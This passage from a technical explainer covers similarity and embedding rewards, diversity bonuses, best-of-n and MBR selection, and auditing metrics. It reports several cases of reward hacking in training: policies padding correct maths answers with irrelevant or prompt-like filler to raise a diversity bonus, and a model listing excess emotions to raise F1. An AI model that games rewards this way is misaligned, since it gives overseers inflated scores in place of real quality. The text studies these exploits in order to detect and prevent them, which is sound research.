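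Their own reward averages four scores: BLEU, the overlap in grammatical structure, the overlap in how values pass between variables, and the similarity of the order in which statements can run. This should treat some differently worded fixes more fairly. But a repaired function usually shares most of its structure with the faulty one, and the formula has no specific penalty for returning the faulty function unchanged. Two of the four scores also divide only by the amount of structure in the reference, so extra code can't lower them.

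The method improved on earlier systems' CodeBLEU scores by 37% and 34% on two datasets, but CodeBLEU shares three components with the reward. The human evaluation, in which the method performed about as well as GPT-4o, is better evidence that its repairs are useful.

Similarity rewards can at least produce competitive models. Nemotron-Cascade's 14-billion-parameter model scored 43.1%, slightly above the 42.2% scored by DeepSWE, a 32-billion-parameter specialist whose developers based its rewards on running its patches. The two models had different starting points and training data, so the comparison doesn't show which reward is better.

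NVIDIA's team used tests wherever practical. For competition programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed every test and 0 otherwise. For bugs in large projects, the team used the judge's similarity score as the reward during training, then used tests to choose among the finished model's patches. In the 2026 work on security flaws, Shen and colleagues rely on running code to decide whether a patch is correct and use similarity only to detect copied fixes.

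The last stage of Nemotron-Cascade's training, which used the similarity reward, raised the 14-billion-parameter model's solve rate from 39.6% to 43.1%. Generating 32 patches per issue and using tests to choose among them raised the rate to 53.8%.

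## What happens when embedding distance itself is the reward?

The rewards for code and reasoning mostly compared characters or words. A developer can instead embed each whole output and base the reward on its distance from other texts. Rewarding closeness to a reference should allow any wording with the right meaning, and rewarding distance from other outputs should keep a policy's answers varied. Earlier results with BERTScore don't show whether either idea works, because BERTScore matches texts token by token.

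### Closeness to a reference in Tibetan

In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used embedding similarity as a reward to improve the Tibetan of Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning on a small, narrow set of texts can damage a model's existing abilities, and they expected a reward based on meaning to do less harm. For translation between Tibetan and Chinese, they fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples and then ran GRPO on about 90,000 more.

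Their reward starts from s, the cosine similarity between the output and the reference:

similarity reward = (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s is above τ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold τ is roughly the similarity the model reached before reinforcement learning. The encoder handles both languages, so a sentence that mixes them might score as well as one written entirely in the right language. A script check therefore adds 1 if the output keeps to one language and 0 if it doesn't, while the similarity reward has a weight of 1.5. The paper calls the check a hard constraint, but the two rewards are added, so a high similarity reward can make up for failing the check. A mixed output with a similarity reward of 0.9 gets 1.35, more than the 1.30 for a consistent output with 0.2.

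| Reward | Similarity to the reference after training |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.559 |
| Embedding and language check | 0.716 |
| BLEU and language check | 0.638 |
| BLEU, embedding and language check | 0.618 |
| BLEU and embedding, no language check | 0.231 |

The outcome is again measured by embedding similarity, which gave the embedding reward an advantage over BLEU. The last row is also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report that without the check, models often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. If mixing had exploited the encoder, similarity should have risen, but it fell far below its starting value. That looks more like a failed training run than a successful exploit. The run also rewarded BLEU, so it doesn't show what the embedding reward would do alone.

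The embedding reward raised BLEU from 0.395 to 0.452, which is one independent sign of progress because BLEU wasn't part of the reward. On its other independent measures, the paper compares the embedding reward with supervised fine-tuning on the full data, not with the BLEU reward.

| Task and measure | Supervised fine-tuning | Embedding reward |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: BLEU | 0.601 | 0.452 |
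| Translation: similarity | 0.828 | 0.716 |
| Translation: preferred by GPT-5.2 | 59.2% | 33.5% |
| Chinese reading test after translation training | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| Headlines: ROUGE-L | 0.310 | 0.253 |
| Headlines: preferred by GPT-5.2 | 35.1% | 51.2% |
| Chinese reading test after headline training | 44.2 | 45.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced better translations by every measure, including the similarity that the other model was trained to raise. No Tibetan readers rated either model. The headlines are the best evidence for the embedding reward, because the judge saw the article and preferred them without seeing a reference.

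The embedding reward also did less damage to the model's Chinese, but this may be due to gentler training rather than the reward itself. The reinforcement learning run used a learning rate 40 times lower than supervised fine-tuning and made one pass over its data instead of three. A model trained just as gently on BLEU might have kept its Chinese equally well, but the paper reports no reading scores for the BLEU runs.

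### Matching an average instead of a single text

A reward for closeness alone favours the output nearest the reference, even when several different answers would be good. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) instead aims to make the policy's average embedding match that of real texts, using a method called energy-based fine-tuning. A frozen copy of the model, made before training, embeds the prompt together with each output.

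Let φ(x) be the embedding of an output x, φ(y) that of the reference, and m the policy's average embedding, in which each output counts in proportion to its probability. The loss is the squared distance between m and φ(y):

‖m − φ(y)‖² = m · m − 2 m · φ(y) + φ(y) · φ(y)

Making x slightly more probable moves m in the direction of φ(x). The reward for x is the rate at which this lowers the loss:

reward(x) = 2 φ(x) · φ(y) − 2 φ(x) · m

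The alignment term, 2 φ(x) · φ(y), rewards similarity to the reference, while the diversity term, 2 φ(x) · m, penalizes similarity to what the policy already tends to write. The method can't compute m exactly, so it uses the average embedding of the other samples for the same prompt.

The diversity term prevents the policy from collapsing onto one output. Suppose that for some kind of prompt, 60% of the references give answer A and 40% give answer B, and that the two embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles. The alignment term alone gives an average reward of 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B, however often the policy gives each, so training on it pushes the policy towards always answering A. The full reward is 1.2 − 2p for A and 0.8 − 2(1 − p) for B, where p is the share of A among the policy's answers. At p = 0.9, A gets −0.6 and B gets 0.6, so B becomes more common. The rewards are equal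 only at p = 0.6, the proportion of A in the references.

The policy can match the references only in features that the embeddings capture. If a sentence and its negation had the same embedding, the loss would determine their combined probability but not how the policy divides it between them.

The main experiments rescaled the embeddings separately for each prompt, a step called whitening. With only four samples in a space of thousands of dimensions, whitening places any two different outputs at right angles. The diversity term then penalizes only exact repetition, so two paraphrases of the same answer incur no penalty. The penalty is 0 for an output that appears once among the four, 1.33 for one that appears twice, and 2 for one that appears four times.

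Jelassi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to write code and Llama 3.2 1B to translate. They compared their method with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, which used unit tests as the reward for code and BLEU for translation. COMET is a learned score for translations. Prediction error measures how poorly the model predicts held-out text from the training dataset, so lower is better.

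| Training | Code, one attempt | Code, best of 16 | Code, prediction error | Translation, COMET | Translation, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 64.4 | 7.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 71.7 | 16.0 |
| Tests or BLEU as reward | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 69.7 | 17.6 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 72.5 | 18.2 |

Energy-based fine-tuning did slightly better on code than a reward based on running the programs, even though it only compared embeddings. It also beat the BLEU reward on both translation scores, BLEU and COMET. But when both methods started from a supervised fine-tuned model, the BLEU-trained model scored higher on BLEU (19.5 against 18.5) and lower on COMET (72.4 against 73.4). On raw code without tests, energy-based fine-tuning solved 54.8% of benchmark problems in one attempt, compared with 50.4% for supervised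 fine-tuning.

The researchers also halved the diversity term or removed it. In runs without next-word prediction, this made the error in predicting real text rise during training, and benchmark results were slightly worse. With enough next-word prediction in the objective, the error fell about as fast as with the full diversity term. Next-word prediction had similarly kept summaries readable when Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE-L.

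Some of the gain may have little to do with meaning. When the researchers replaced the frozen copy with an untrained network of random weights, results fell only modestly. Such a network may still give similar embeddings to outputs that share tokens, so the reward may partly measure text overlap.

The set-up also left little room for exploits. Every output had as many tokens as its reference, eight for code and four for translation, so the policy couldn't raise its reward by padding. Nobody has tested the method on long answers or on models with more than seven billion parameters. The method is also slow, taking about 36 hours for one pass over the code data, compared with half an hour for supervised fine-tuning.

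### Bonuses for being different

In energy-based fine-tuning, the reference limits how far outputs can usefully spread. A diversity bonus, which rewards outputs for differing from one another or from earlier ones, has no such limit, and a separate reward has to ensure quality.

Embedding distance can serve as a reward in automated red-teaming, where developers train a model to write prompts that make another model misbehave, so that they can fix the weaknesses it finds. If the reward depends only on success, the red-teaming model can find one weakness and keep exploiting it. A bonus for prompts whose embeddings are far from those of earlier prompts encourages it to look for others, though an old attack in new wording could also earn the bonus.

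*Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applies a diversity bonus to ordinary tasks. The method samples several outputs for a prompt, usually four, and puts the similarities between their embeddings in a matrix. The bonus grows with the determinant of this matrix, which is the squared volume of the shape the embeddings span. For two outputs with cosine similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², so it is 0 if the outputs are identical and 1 if their embeddings are at right angles.

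The average distance between outputs would be simpler than the determinant, but a policy can maximise it with very few distinct answers. If distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, four outputs whose embeddings are at right angles to one another have an average distance of 1. Two copies of one text and two of another whose embedding points in the opposite direction average 1.33. The determinant is 1 for the four different outputs and 0 for the two pairs of copies.

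Text embeddings rarely point in opposite directions, but a similar problem appeared in a model trained to recommend a city to visit. With no diversity bonus, it chose Tokyo 97 times out of 100. With average distance as the bonus, it chose New Orleans or Asheville 85 times out of 100. With the determinant as the bonus, it recommended eleven cities, though three of them made up 86 of the recommendations.

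On school maths problems, the determinant bonus left single-attempt accuracy about the same (76.3%, compared with 76.8% without it) but raised the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts from 87.9% to 91.2%. Variety can be useful when a separate method can pick out the right answer.

The strength of the bonus depends partly on a setting meant to keep the calculation stable. The method takes the logarithm of the determinant, which would fall towards minus infinity as outputs became identical. To prevent this, it adds a number γ to each diagonal entry of the matrix. For two outputs, the logarithm is then

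log((1 + γ)² − c²)

With γ = 1, going from identical outputs to outputs whose embeddings are at right angles raises this by 0.29. With γ = 0.1, it rises by 1.75, about six times as much. When Chen and colleagues lowered γ from 1 to 0.1 on an instruction-following task, the outputs became much more varied, but their average score from a reward model fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

### A correct answer followed by filler

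The maths result came from training with a reward model that scored the whole response. When Chen and colleagues instead rewarded only a correct final answer, the policy learned to exploit the diversity bonus by solving the problem and then adding random or irrelevant text.

In one example, the policy correctly calculated that a girl had 110 coins. It then generated an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five and began to solve it. The correctness reward depended only on the answer about the coins, but the embedding covered the entire response. Different filler in each sample could therefore increase the distance between embeddings without affecting the correctness reward.

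The researchers tried to stop this by multiplying the diversity bonus by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the response, so that irrelevant responses would earn less. The policy switched to filler that resembled the prompt. In one response, it correctly calculated that a man named Bobby spent five hours on lunches and breaks, then made up a new problem about walking Bobby's dog and solved it. The extra problem shared a name and a style with the prompt, and such similarities raise the cosine even when the text serves no purpose.

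Scoring the whole response with a reward model removed the exploit, but Chen and colleagues list the need for a reward model as a limitation of their method. Many developers train on maths by checking only the final answer, because this is simple and effective. Computing the embedding only from the text before the final answer would remove the incentive to add filler after it. They didn't test this, and the policy might put the filler earlier instead.

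### Long lists of emotions

A related exploit appeared with a reward that matches meanings through groups of words instead of embeddings. In *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026), a model that names the emotions in a recording learned to produce long lists of them. *AffectGPT-RL* followed with further tests in May.

The score first reduces each word to its base form, so "happiness" becomes "happy". It then merges synonyms such as "joyful" and "happy", and assigns each word to a broad category on an emotion wheel, a chart that arranges specific emotions around basic ones. It computes F1 between the set of categories in the output and the set in the correct list, and averages the results over five wheels.

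A set counts each category once, so "happy, joyful, cheerful" scores the same as "happy" if all three words share a category. A word from a wrong category lowers precision, but guessing can still raise the expected score. Suppose the correct categories are happiness and surprise, and the model has named only happiness, for an F1 of 0.67. Another word for happiness leaves F1 unchanged, a word for surprise raises it to 1, and a word from a wrong category lowers it to 0.50. Adding a word therefore raises F1 on average if the chance that it matches surprise is more than half the chance that it falls in a wrong category.

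The researchers tried three penalties, each a multiplier that reduces the reward when the output has more words (a) than the correct list (b). The table shows the share of the reward that remains when the model gives twelve words instead of four, and the benchmark score after training.

| Penalty | Reward kept for 12 words instead of 4 | Benchmark score | Overlong lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 68.39 | Yes |
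| log b / log a | 56% | 68.05 | No |
| b / a | 33% | 67.79 | No |
| 1 / (a − b + 1) | 11% | 67.60 | No |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The strictest also caused what the paper calls reward degradation, so the researchers preferred the other two. Those two averaged 68.00 and 68.05 over three runs, so their accuracy does not clearly differ. The logarithmic penalty is the mildest of the three for longer lists, but it is the harshest when the correct list contains only one word, because log b is then 0 and any longer answer loses its whole reward.

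Reinforcement learning on this score also slightly lowered results on four tests of classifying a speaker's sentiment as positive or negative. The researchers attribute this partly to the model naming subtle emotions where a simple label would be enough.

### What the exploits share

With both the maths filler and the emotion lists, the policy found text that did not affect one part of the reward but could raise another. Text after the maths answer did not affect the correctness check but raised the diversity bonus. The emotion score did not count repeated categories, so extra words could bring new matches at little risk. Neither exploit involved copying a reference, so a check for parroting would have missed both.

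Once every sampled answer to a problem is correct, the diversity bonus alone determines the advantages in GRPO, as does the critics' bonus for matching human arguments. Training then favours the response with the most distinctive filler.

The successful remedies measured the unwanted text directly. The reward model scored the filler along with the answer, and the length penalties counted the extra words. Multiplying by another cosine failed because it added a second similarity measure, which the policy could also increase with filler.

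## What happens when many answers are sampled and the most similar one is kept?

A similarity score can change what users see even if nobody trains a model on it, because the outputs that best-of-n keeps follow a different distribution from the ones the model generates. One example is choosing the refinement closest to a critique. When there is no reference or critique, the program can keep the output most similar to the other samples.

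### How far selection moves the outputs

The usual measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the factor by which selection makes an output more likely, averaged over the selected outputs.

Suppose every output is rare and no two outputs have the same score. An output that beats a share u of everything the model might write wins only if the other n − 1 samples all score lower. Selection therefore makes it n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. Among winners, log u averages −1/n, which gives

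KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, this is 1.84 for 16 samples and only 6.63 for 2,048.

The formula is an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers used it as an exact value. If a model has only two possible answers and gives each half the time, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however many samples the program draws. They also show that the winner beats a fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for 16 samples, as judged by the score used to select it.

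Neither limit concerns quality. A program that kept the output with the most commas would obey both.

### How much of the gain is error

Suppose an output's score is its quality plus an independent error, and quality and error each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of 16 scores is then about 2.50 on average. Half of that is error, so picking the output with the highest score raises quality by only 1.25 on average. Picking by a score without error would raise it by 1.77.

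| Samples | KL divergence, at most | Quality gained with a perfect score | Quality gained with the noisy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 2.29 |

Selection with the noisy score takes about 100 samples to match a perfect score with 16. As the number of samples grows, the gap between the selected answer's score and its quality widens, which is a form of overfitting even though no model is being trained. Under these assumptions, more sampling still always helps.

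That changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. In a simulation for *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) added a random error to each output's quality and kept the output with the highest total from up to 65,536 samples. With bell-curve errors, the quality of the selected output kept rising as the number of samples grew. With moderately heavy tails, it usually peaked at around 100 to 1,000 samples and then declined. With the most extreme distribution they tried, selection never produced a clear gain, because a very high total almost always came from a huge error.

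The same pattern appears in a simpler example, where a score is perfect except for a rare flaw. One output in 1,000 contains something that makes it score above all normal outputs, although its quality is only average. With 16 samples, the flaw rarely appears and the average gain is 1.74. With 1,000 samples, at least one flawed output appears 63% of the time, and the average gain drops to 1.19. With 10,000 samples, it is almost zero.

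Kwa and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can fail catastrophically, with a policy earning unlimited reward without becoming any better, and they note that a bounded reward prevents this. Cosine similarity and ROUGE never exceed 1, but that limit doesn't stop best-of-n from picking flawed answers, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Squeezing all scores into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order would leave every winner the same, including the flawed ones.

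A later paper, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows that the expected reward of the best of n samples grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ) when the reward's tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to a constant scale. This result covers some heavy tails, but the tails in the simulation are heavier than those it covers. The bound applies to the reward, so it doesn't guarantee that quality improves.

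### Choosing summaries by ROUGE

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) ran the classic experiment on selecting by overlap in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They had a model with 1.3 billion parameters write up to 2,048 summaries of each Reddit post, then kept the best one according to either ROUGE or one of three reward models trained on human comparisons. People compared the selected summaries with human-written ones.

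When answers were selected by ROUGE, quality peaked at fewer samples than with any of the reward models, and the peak was substantially lower. Quality also fell much faster as more answers were sampled beyond that point.

ROUGE was a weak measure of quality. It agreed with people about 57% of the time when they compared two summaries from models trained only by supervised learning, while the noisy score in the table above would agree 75% of the time. Under the bell-curve assumptions, using a score with 57% agreement to pick the best of 16 samples would raise quality by only about 0.39. This estimate is somewhat low for ROUGE because people also disagree with one another. But low agreement alone can't explain the decline, since selecting by a weak score with bell-curve errors would still improve quality slowly. The summaries with the highest ROUGE must have had larger errors than ordinary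 ones, or errors that came at the expense of quality.

ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. It matched people's choice between two summaries from a model trained on human feedback only about 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

When Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning to push a policy hard against an early reward model, the reward model eventually tended to give higher scores to summaries that people liked less. At the same average reward, policies trained this way and best-of-n produced summaries of similar quality, although the trained policies had moved further from the original model. The reward a method reaches may therefore be a better warning sign of declining quality than its distance from the original model.

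### Keeping the most typical answer

ROUGE needs a reference, which a deployed model doesn't have. *Minimum Bayes risk decoding*, or MBR, uses the model's own samples as substitutes. It scores each sample h by its average similarity to all N samples and keeps the one with the highest average:

score(h) = (1/N) × (sum of similarity(h, y) over all samples y)

The name "minimum Bayes risk decoding" comes from decision theory, where Bayes risk is the expected loss of a decision. If the samples represent the answers a good writer might give, the selected answer has the highest expected similarity to a good one. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, point out that this depends on the model resembling human translators and on the metric still working for the unusual texts that selection finds.

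Suppose a model is asked which planet has the most known moons, and three answers are sampled. The correct answer is Saturn, and similarity is measured by ROUGE-L F1. The averages below leave out each sample's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and so doesn't affect the ranking.

| Sample | Similarity to the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter has the most moons | 0.91 and 0.80 | 0.85 |
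| Jupiter has the most known moons | 0.91 and 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Saturn has the most moons | 0.80 and 0.73 | 0.76 |

MBR keeps the first answer because two samples share its mistake. If two of the three had named Saturn in similar words, MBR would have kept a correct answer.

When differences in wording matter little, MBR works much like a majority vote. It makes the model's usual answer more common, which helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 60% of its samples, the majority of 15 samples is correct 79% of the time. If it answers correctly in only 40%, the majority is correct 21% of the time.

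When answers are open-ended, a correct one in unusual words can lose to a wrong one in familiar words. The choice also reflects the similarity metric's biases. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) found that MBR favours short translations if its metric does. But choosing the most typical answer can also protect against errors. The same paper found MBR more robust than beam search, which looks for the most probable translation, when the training data contained sentences that had been copied instead of translated.

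### When consensus improved translations

Freitag and colleagues generated 1,000 translations per sentence, used MBR with each of several metrics to choose one, and had professional translators evaluate the results. ChrF counts shared character sequences, while YiSi matches words by their embeddings, much as BERTScore does. BLEURT is a neural network trained on human ratings to score a translation against a reference. The table gives the results for English to German.

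| Translation | BLEU against a human reference | Translators' error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 2.14 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.1 | 29.2 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.2 | 25.4 | 1.66 |
| Second human translation | 31.5 | 0.39 |

Apart from the human translation, only the two BLEURT versions did significantly better than beam search. YiSi had the worst error score, so replacing word overlap with embedding overlap didn't help here. From German to English, the differences were smaller and YiSi did slightly better than beam search.

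As in the earlier experiment that used BLEURT as a training reward, BLEU fell while the translations improved, here by 5 to 9 points.

### The selecting metric gains most

This matters for interpreting *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, a September 2026 study of metric overfitting by Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues. They chose among 256 candidate German translations of each English sentence and measured the results with six automatic metrics, including COMET, a neural network that, like BLEURT, learned from human ratings.

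They also tried two variants of MBR. Probabilistic MBR calculates only some of the similarities and estimates the rest. Model-based MBR weights the samples by the probability the model gives them, while standard MBR weights them equally. The table shows changes relative to the model's translations without MBR, using the largest set of comparison texts.

| Selecting metric | Variant | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU |
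|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | Standard | +7.361 | −1.380 |
| BLEURT | Probabilistic | +6.863 | −1.401 |
| BLEURT | Model-based | +7.486 | −1.818 |
| COMET | Standard | +8.004 | −0.500 |
| COMET | Probabilistic | +7.582 | −0.873 |
| COMET | Model-based | +8.049 | −0.813 |

Neither variant removed the effect. It also appeared in the other direction, as selecting by BLEU with the standard method raised BLEU by 0.900 but lowered COMET by 0.186 and BLEURT by 0.115.

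In all six rows of the table, the metrics not used for selection also improved on average, although Soetedjo and colleagues describe the selecting metric's gain as coming at the expense of other metrics. For example, selecting by COMET with the standard method raised BLEURT by 3.3 points. The selecting metric clearly exaggerates the improvement, but these results don't show that the translations got worse overall.

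In one of the study's examples, the model's ordinary translation used "verschieben", the normal German verb for postponing a meeting. Selection by chrF instead gave a version with "postponieren", which looks like the English word with a German ending.

As a remedy, the researchers put the similarities between all the samples in a table and keep only its strongest patterns before averaging. They expect these patterns to reflect real agreement and the rest to be mostly noise. This worked well for learned metrics but less well for overlap scores, where agreement and noise were harder to separate.

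### What people thought, and why mixing metrics helped

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) supplied the missing human ratings for a newer model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, which wrote 128 translations per passage. The researchers selected some translations with MBR and others with metrics that judge a translation from the source text alone. Raters made professional-style error annotations for 400 passages in each of six language pairs, with one rater per passage.

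Selecting translations with a single metric generally did no better than greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at each step, and in four cases it did significantly worse. Yet other neural metrics gave the selected translations higher scores, so evaluating with a different metric didn't solve the problem.

In one example, a seller says that a parcel has not been sent yet but can go out that afternoon. MBR with either of two learned metrics chose a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater marked this as a serious error. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR may favour a fluent mistake if many samples contain it, because some metrics compare the samples only with one another, not with the source. They don't report how many samples contained this mistake.

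The results seem to conflict with BLEURT's earlier success. Kovacs and colleagues think this may be because models have improved. Selection used to make translations more fluent, but Gemini's ordinary translations were already fluent, so there was less to gain and losses in accuracy were easier to see.

A mixture of metrics did better. Each metric ranked the 128 translations, and the program kept the one with the best average rank. The best mixture combined overlap scores, learned metrics and metrics that use the source text. Overall, raters significantly preferred its choices to the translations from greedy decoding, and this mixture was the best system in five of the six language pairs.

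In the bell-curve example, averaging four scores with equally large, independent errors halves the standard deviation of the error, so the gain in quality from 16 samples rises from 1.25 to 1.58. If all four scores make the same errors, averaging them doesn't help. Several learned metrics trained on the same human ratings may therefore help less than a more varied set of metrics.

### Similarity as a brake

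Best-of-n with a reward model can also go wrong. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, about the level of disagreement in real annotations. Performance declined beyond 16 samples.

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, use similarity to limit this. They add the MBR score to the reward:

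total = reward + β × (average cosine similarity to the samples)

An output that exploits a flaw in the reward model is often unlike the other samples. Suppose such an output has a reward of 5 and an average cosine of 0.4, while a normal answer has a reward of 4 and an average cosine of 0.8. Each output's score is its reward plus β times its average cosine. With β = 3, the scores are 6.2 and 6.4, so the normal answer is selected. With β = 2, they are 5.8 and 5.6, so the unusual output is still selected.

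In tests, a penalty based on the model's probabilities worked less well than one based on embeddings, and it usually failed to improve on plain best-of-n. It treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as completely different outputs, while embeddings place them close together.

With up to 128 samples, the combined method beat both best-of-n and MBR alone in most settings. The reward model used for selection scored its answers lower, but a more accurate reward model scored them higher, as expected if combining the methods reduced reward hacking. The evaluation relied on reward models and GPT-4o, so it doesn't show whether people preferred the answers.

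The best β also ranged from 0.05 to 20, depending on the reward model and the data. The researchers chose it using scores from the more accurate model, though as few as ten examples were enough. A team without reliable scores for those examples would have to guess the value of β.

Similarity plays a smaller role here than in plain MBR. The reward model still scores quality, and the cosine term only penalises unusual answers, including unusually good ones. If most samples share a flaw that the reward model scores highly, the penalty favours answers with that flaw.

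### Training on the winners

MBR takes a lot of computation because it compares every sample with every other. With 128 samples, it needs up to 16,384 comparisons for one answer. Developers can avoid these comparisons when answering by using rejection sampling, which trains the model on the selected samples so that it produces similar outputs in a single attempt.

The model also learns to produce the features that raise the score. Suppose 10% of a model's answers open with a stock phrase, and those answers always score higher than the rest. With 16 samples per prompt, 81% of the selected answers contain the phrase. If the fine-tuned model uses the phrase at that rate, almost every answer selected in a second round will contain it, even though the phrase may not have made the answers any better.

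A team that uses a metric only to select answers can change it and immediately get different selections, because the original model still produces its full range of outputs. A model fine-tuned with the metric continues to favor outputs that scored well, even after the metric is removed. A new metric can choose only among what the fine-tuned model writes, and outputs that the old metric scored low may have become rare.

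Selecting outputs with a metric also makes evaluation harder. *MBR and QE Finetuning* (2023) trained translation models on outputs that MBR had selected with BLEURT. The paper warns that these models may overfit to BLEURT, so a high BLEURT score shows that a model has learned from the selection but isn't an unbiased measure of quality. The paper relies mainly on a version of COMET instead. But that metric was trained on the same human ratings as BLEURT and could share some of its errors, so the researchers also ran a human evaluation.

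Selecting answers with a similarity term can also improve models trained on those answers. Jinnai and colleagues used their selected answers for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the chosen answer in a pair more likely relative to the rejected one. They used the sample with the lowest reward as the rejected answer. Models trained on answers selected with the similarity term scored higher than models trained on plain best-of-n selections, again according to the more accurate reward model.

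## How can a team find a hidden similarity reward and tell whether it is being gamed?

A team can keep its evaluation independent of its selection metric only if it knows everywhere it used that metric, because even a forgotten data filter can distort the results. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when developers of translation systems use the same or related metrics for tuning and evaluation. They examined training data filtering and output selection, and found strongly distorted scores for individual translations, even under metrics that nobody had optimised directly.

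### An inventory of comparisons

For every step that drops, ranks or weights text, the team should write down which two texts the step compares and what text would score highest. Searching the code for names such as "difflib", "rouge" and "cosine_similarity" finds many of these steps, and searching for thresholds and sorting finds more. Outside datasets may also have been filtered. Choosing which saved version of a model to release counts too. A team that saves ten versions during training and releases the one with the best ROUGE-L has selected by ROUGE-L, whatever the reward was.

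An inventory for an invented model that revises summaries might look like this:

| Step | Texts compared | What would score highest | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop near-duplicate prompts | A prompt and earlier prompts | An old question in new words | 50% |
| Drop refusals | An answer and a phrase list | Any answer without the phrases, even a harmful one | 97% |
| Choose a revision by cosine | A revision and its critique | A copy of the critique | 1 in 8 |
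| Choose a saved version by ROUGE-L | Its outputs and the references | The version closest to the references' wording | 1 in 10 |

The last column shows roughly how much each step shifts the distribution of texts. A filter that keeps a share c of the texts makes each kept text 1/c times as common, so the KL divergence from the unfiltered data is log(1/c). That is 0.69 for the first filter and 0.03 for the second, while choosing one of eight revisions gives at most 1.20. A filter that keeps only 5% gives 3.0, more than best-of-16. But a small shift can still matter, since the 3% that the phrase list removes may include nearly all the refusals.

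### Baselines and separate metrics

The easiest test is to repeat a selection step with random choice and have people compare the results. This detects a score that adds nothing, as it did when Scheurer and colleagues chose refinements by their similarity to critiques. A team needs about 190 comparisons for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true preference rate of 60% from 50%, and about 780 if the true rate is 55%.

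A team can check whether a score works only because it tracks length by comparing it with a baseline that always picks the longest output. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, found signs that reference-free metrics for summaries and dialogue may rely on length, word overlap and perplexity. If the score is an F1 against short references, picking the shortest output is the better baseline.

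A metric not used in training can help a team detect gains that exist only on the training score. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used one learned metric to choose translations, evaluated them with five others and added human ratings for English to Japanese. If the separate metric falls while the reward rises, the model may be gaming the reward. If both rise, this is weak evidence of real improvement when the two are related, as Pombal and colleagues found. For instance, BLEU is a poor check on ROUGE-L because both count shared words. A program that runs generated code or checks facts against a search engine is a better choice.

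### When the score rises and the ratings don't

A single evaluation at the end of training can't show when quality stopped improving. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on maths problems with a deliberate loophole in the prompt. The proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward, which they measured with the loophole removed, peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two.

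That reward wasn't a similarity score, and a program could check the maths. For open-ended answers, people have to rate outputs at several strengths of optimisation to get the second curve, such as at different training steps, values of n in best-of-n or filter thresholds.

Suppose a team trains a model with ROUGE-L F1 as the reward, against references that average 110 words. At each stage, raters make 400 comparisons between the model's answers and the starting model's. All the numbers are invented.

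| Training steps | ROUGE-L | Average words per answer | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 210 | 50%, by definition |
| 100 | 0.29 | 170 | 57% |
| 200 | 0.33 | 140 | 58% |
| 400 | 0.37 | 115 | 57% |

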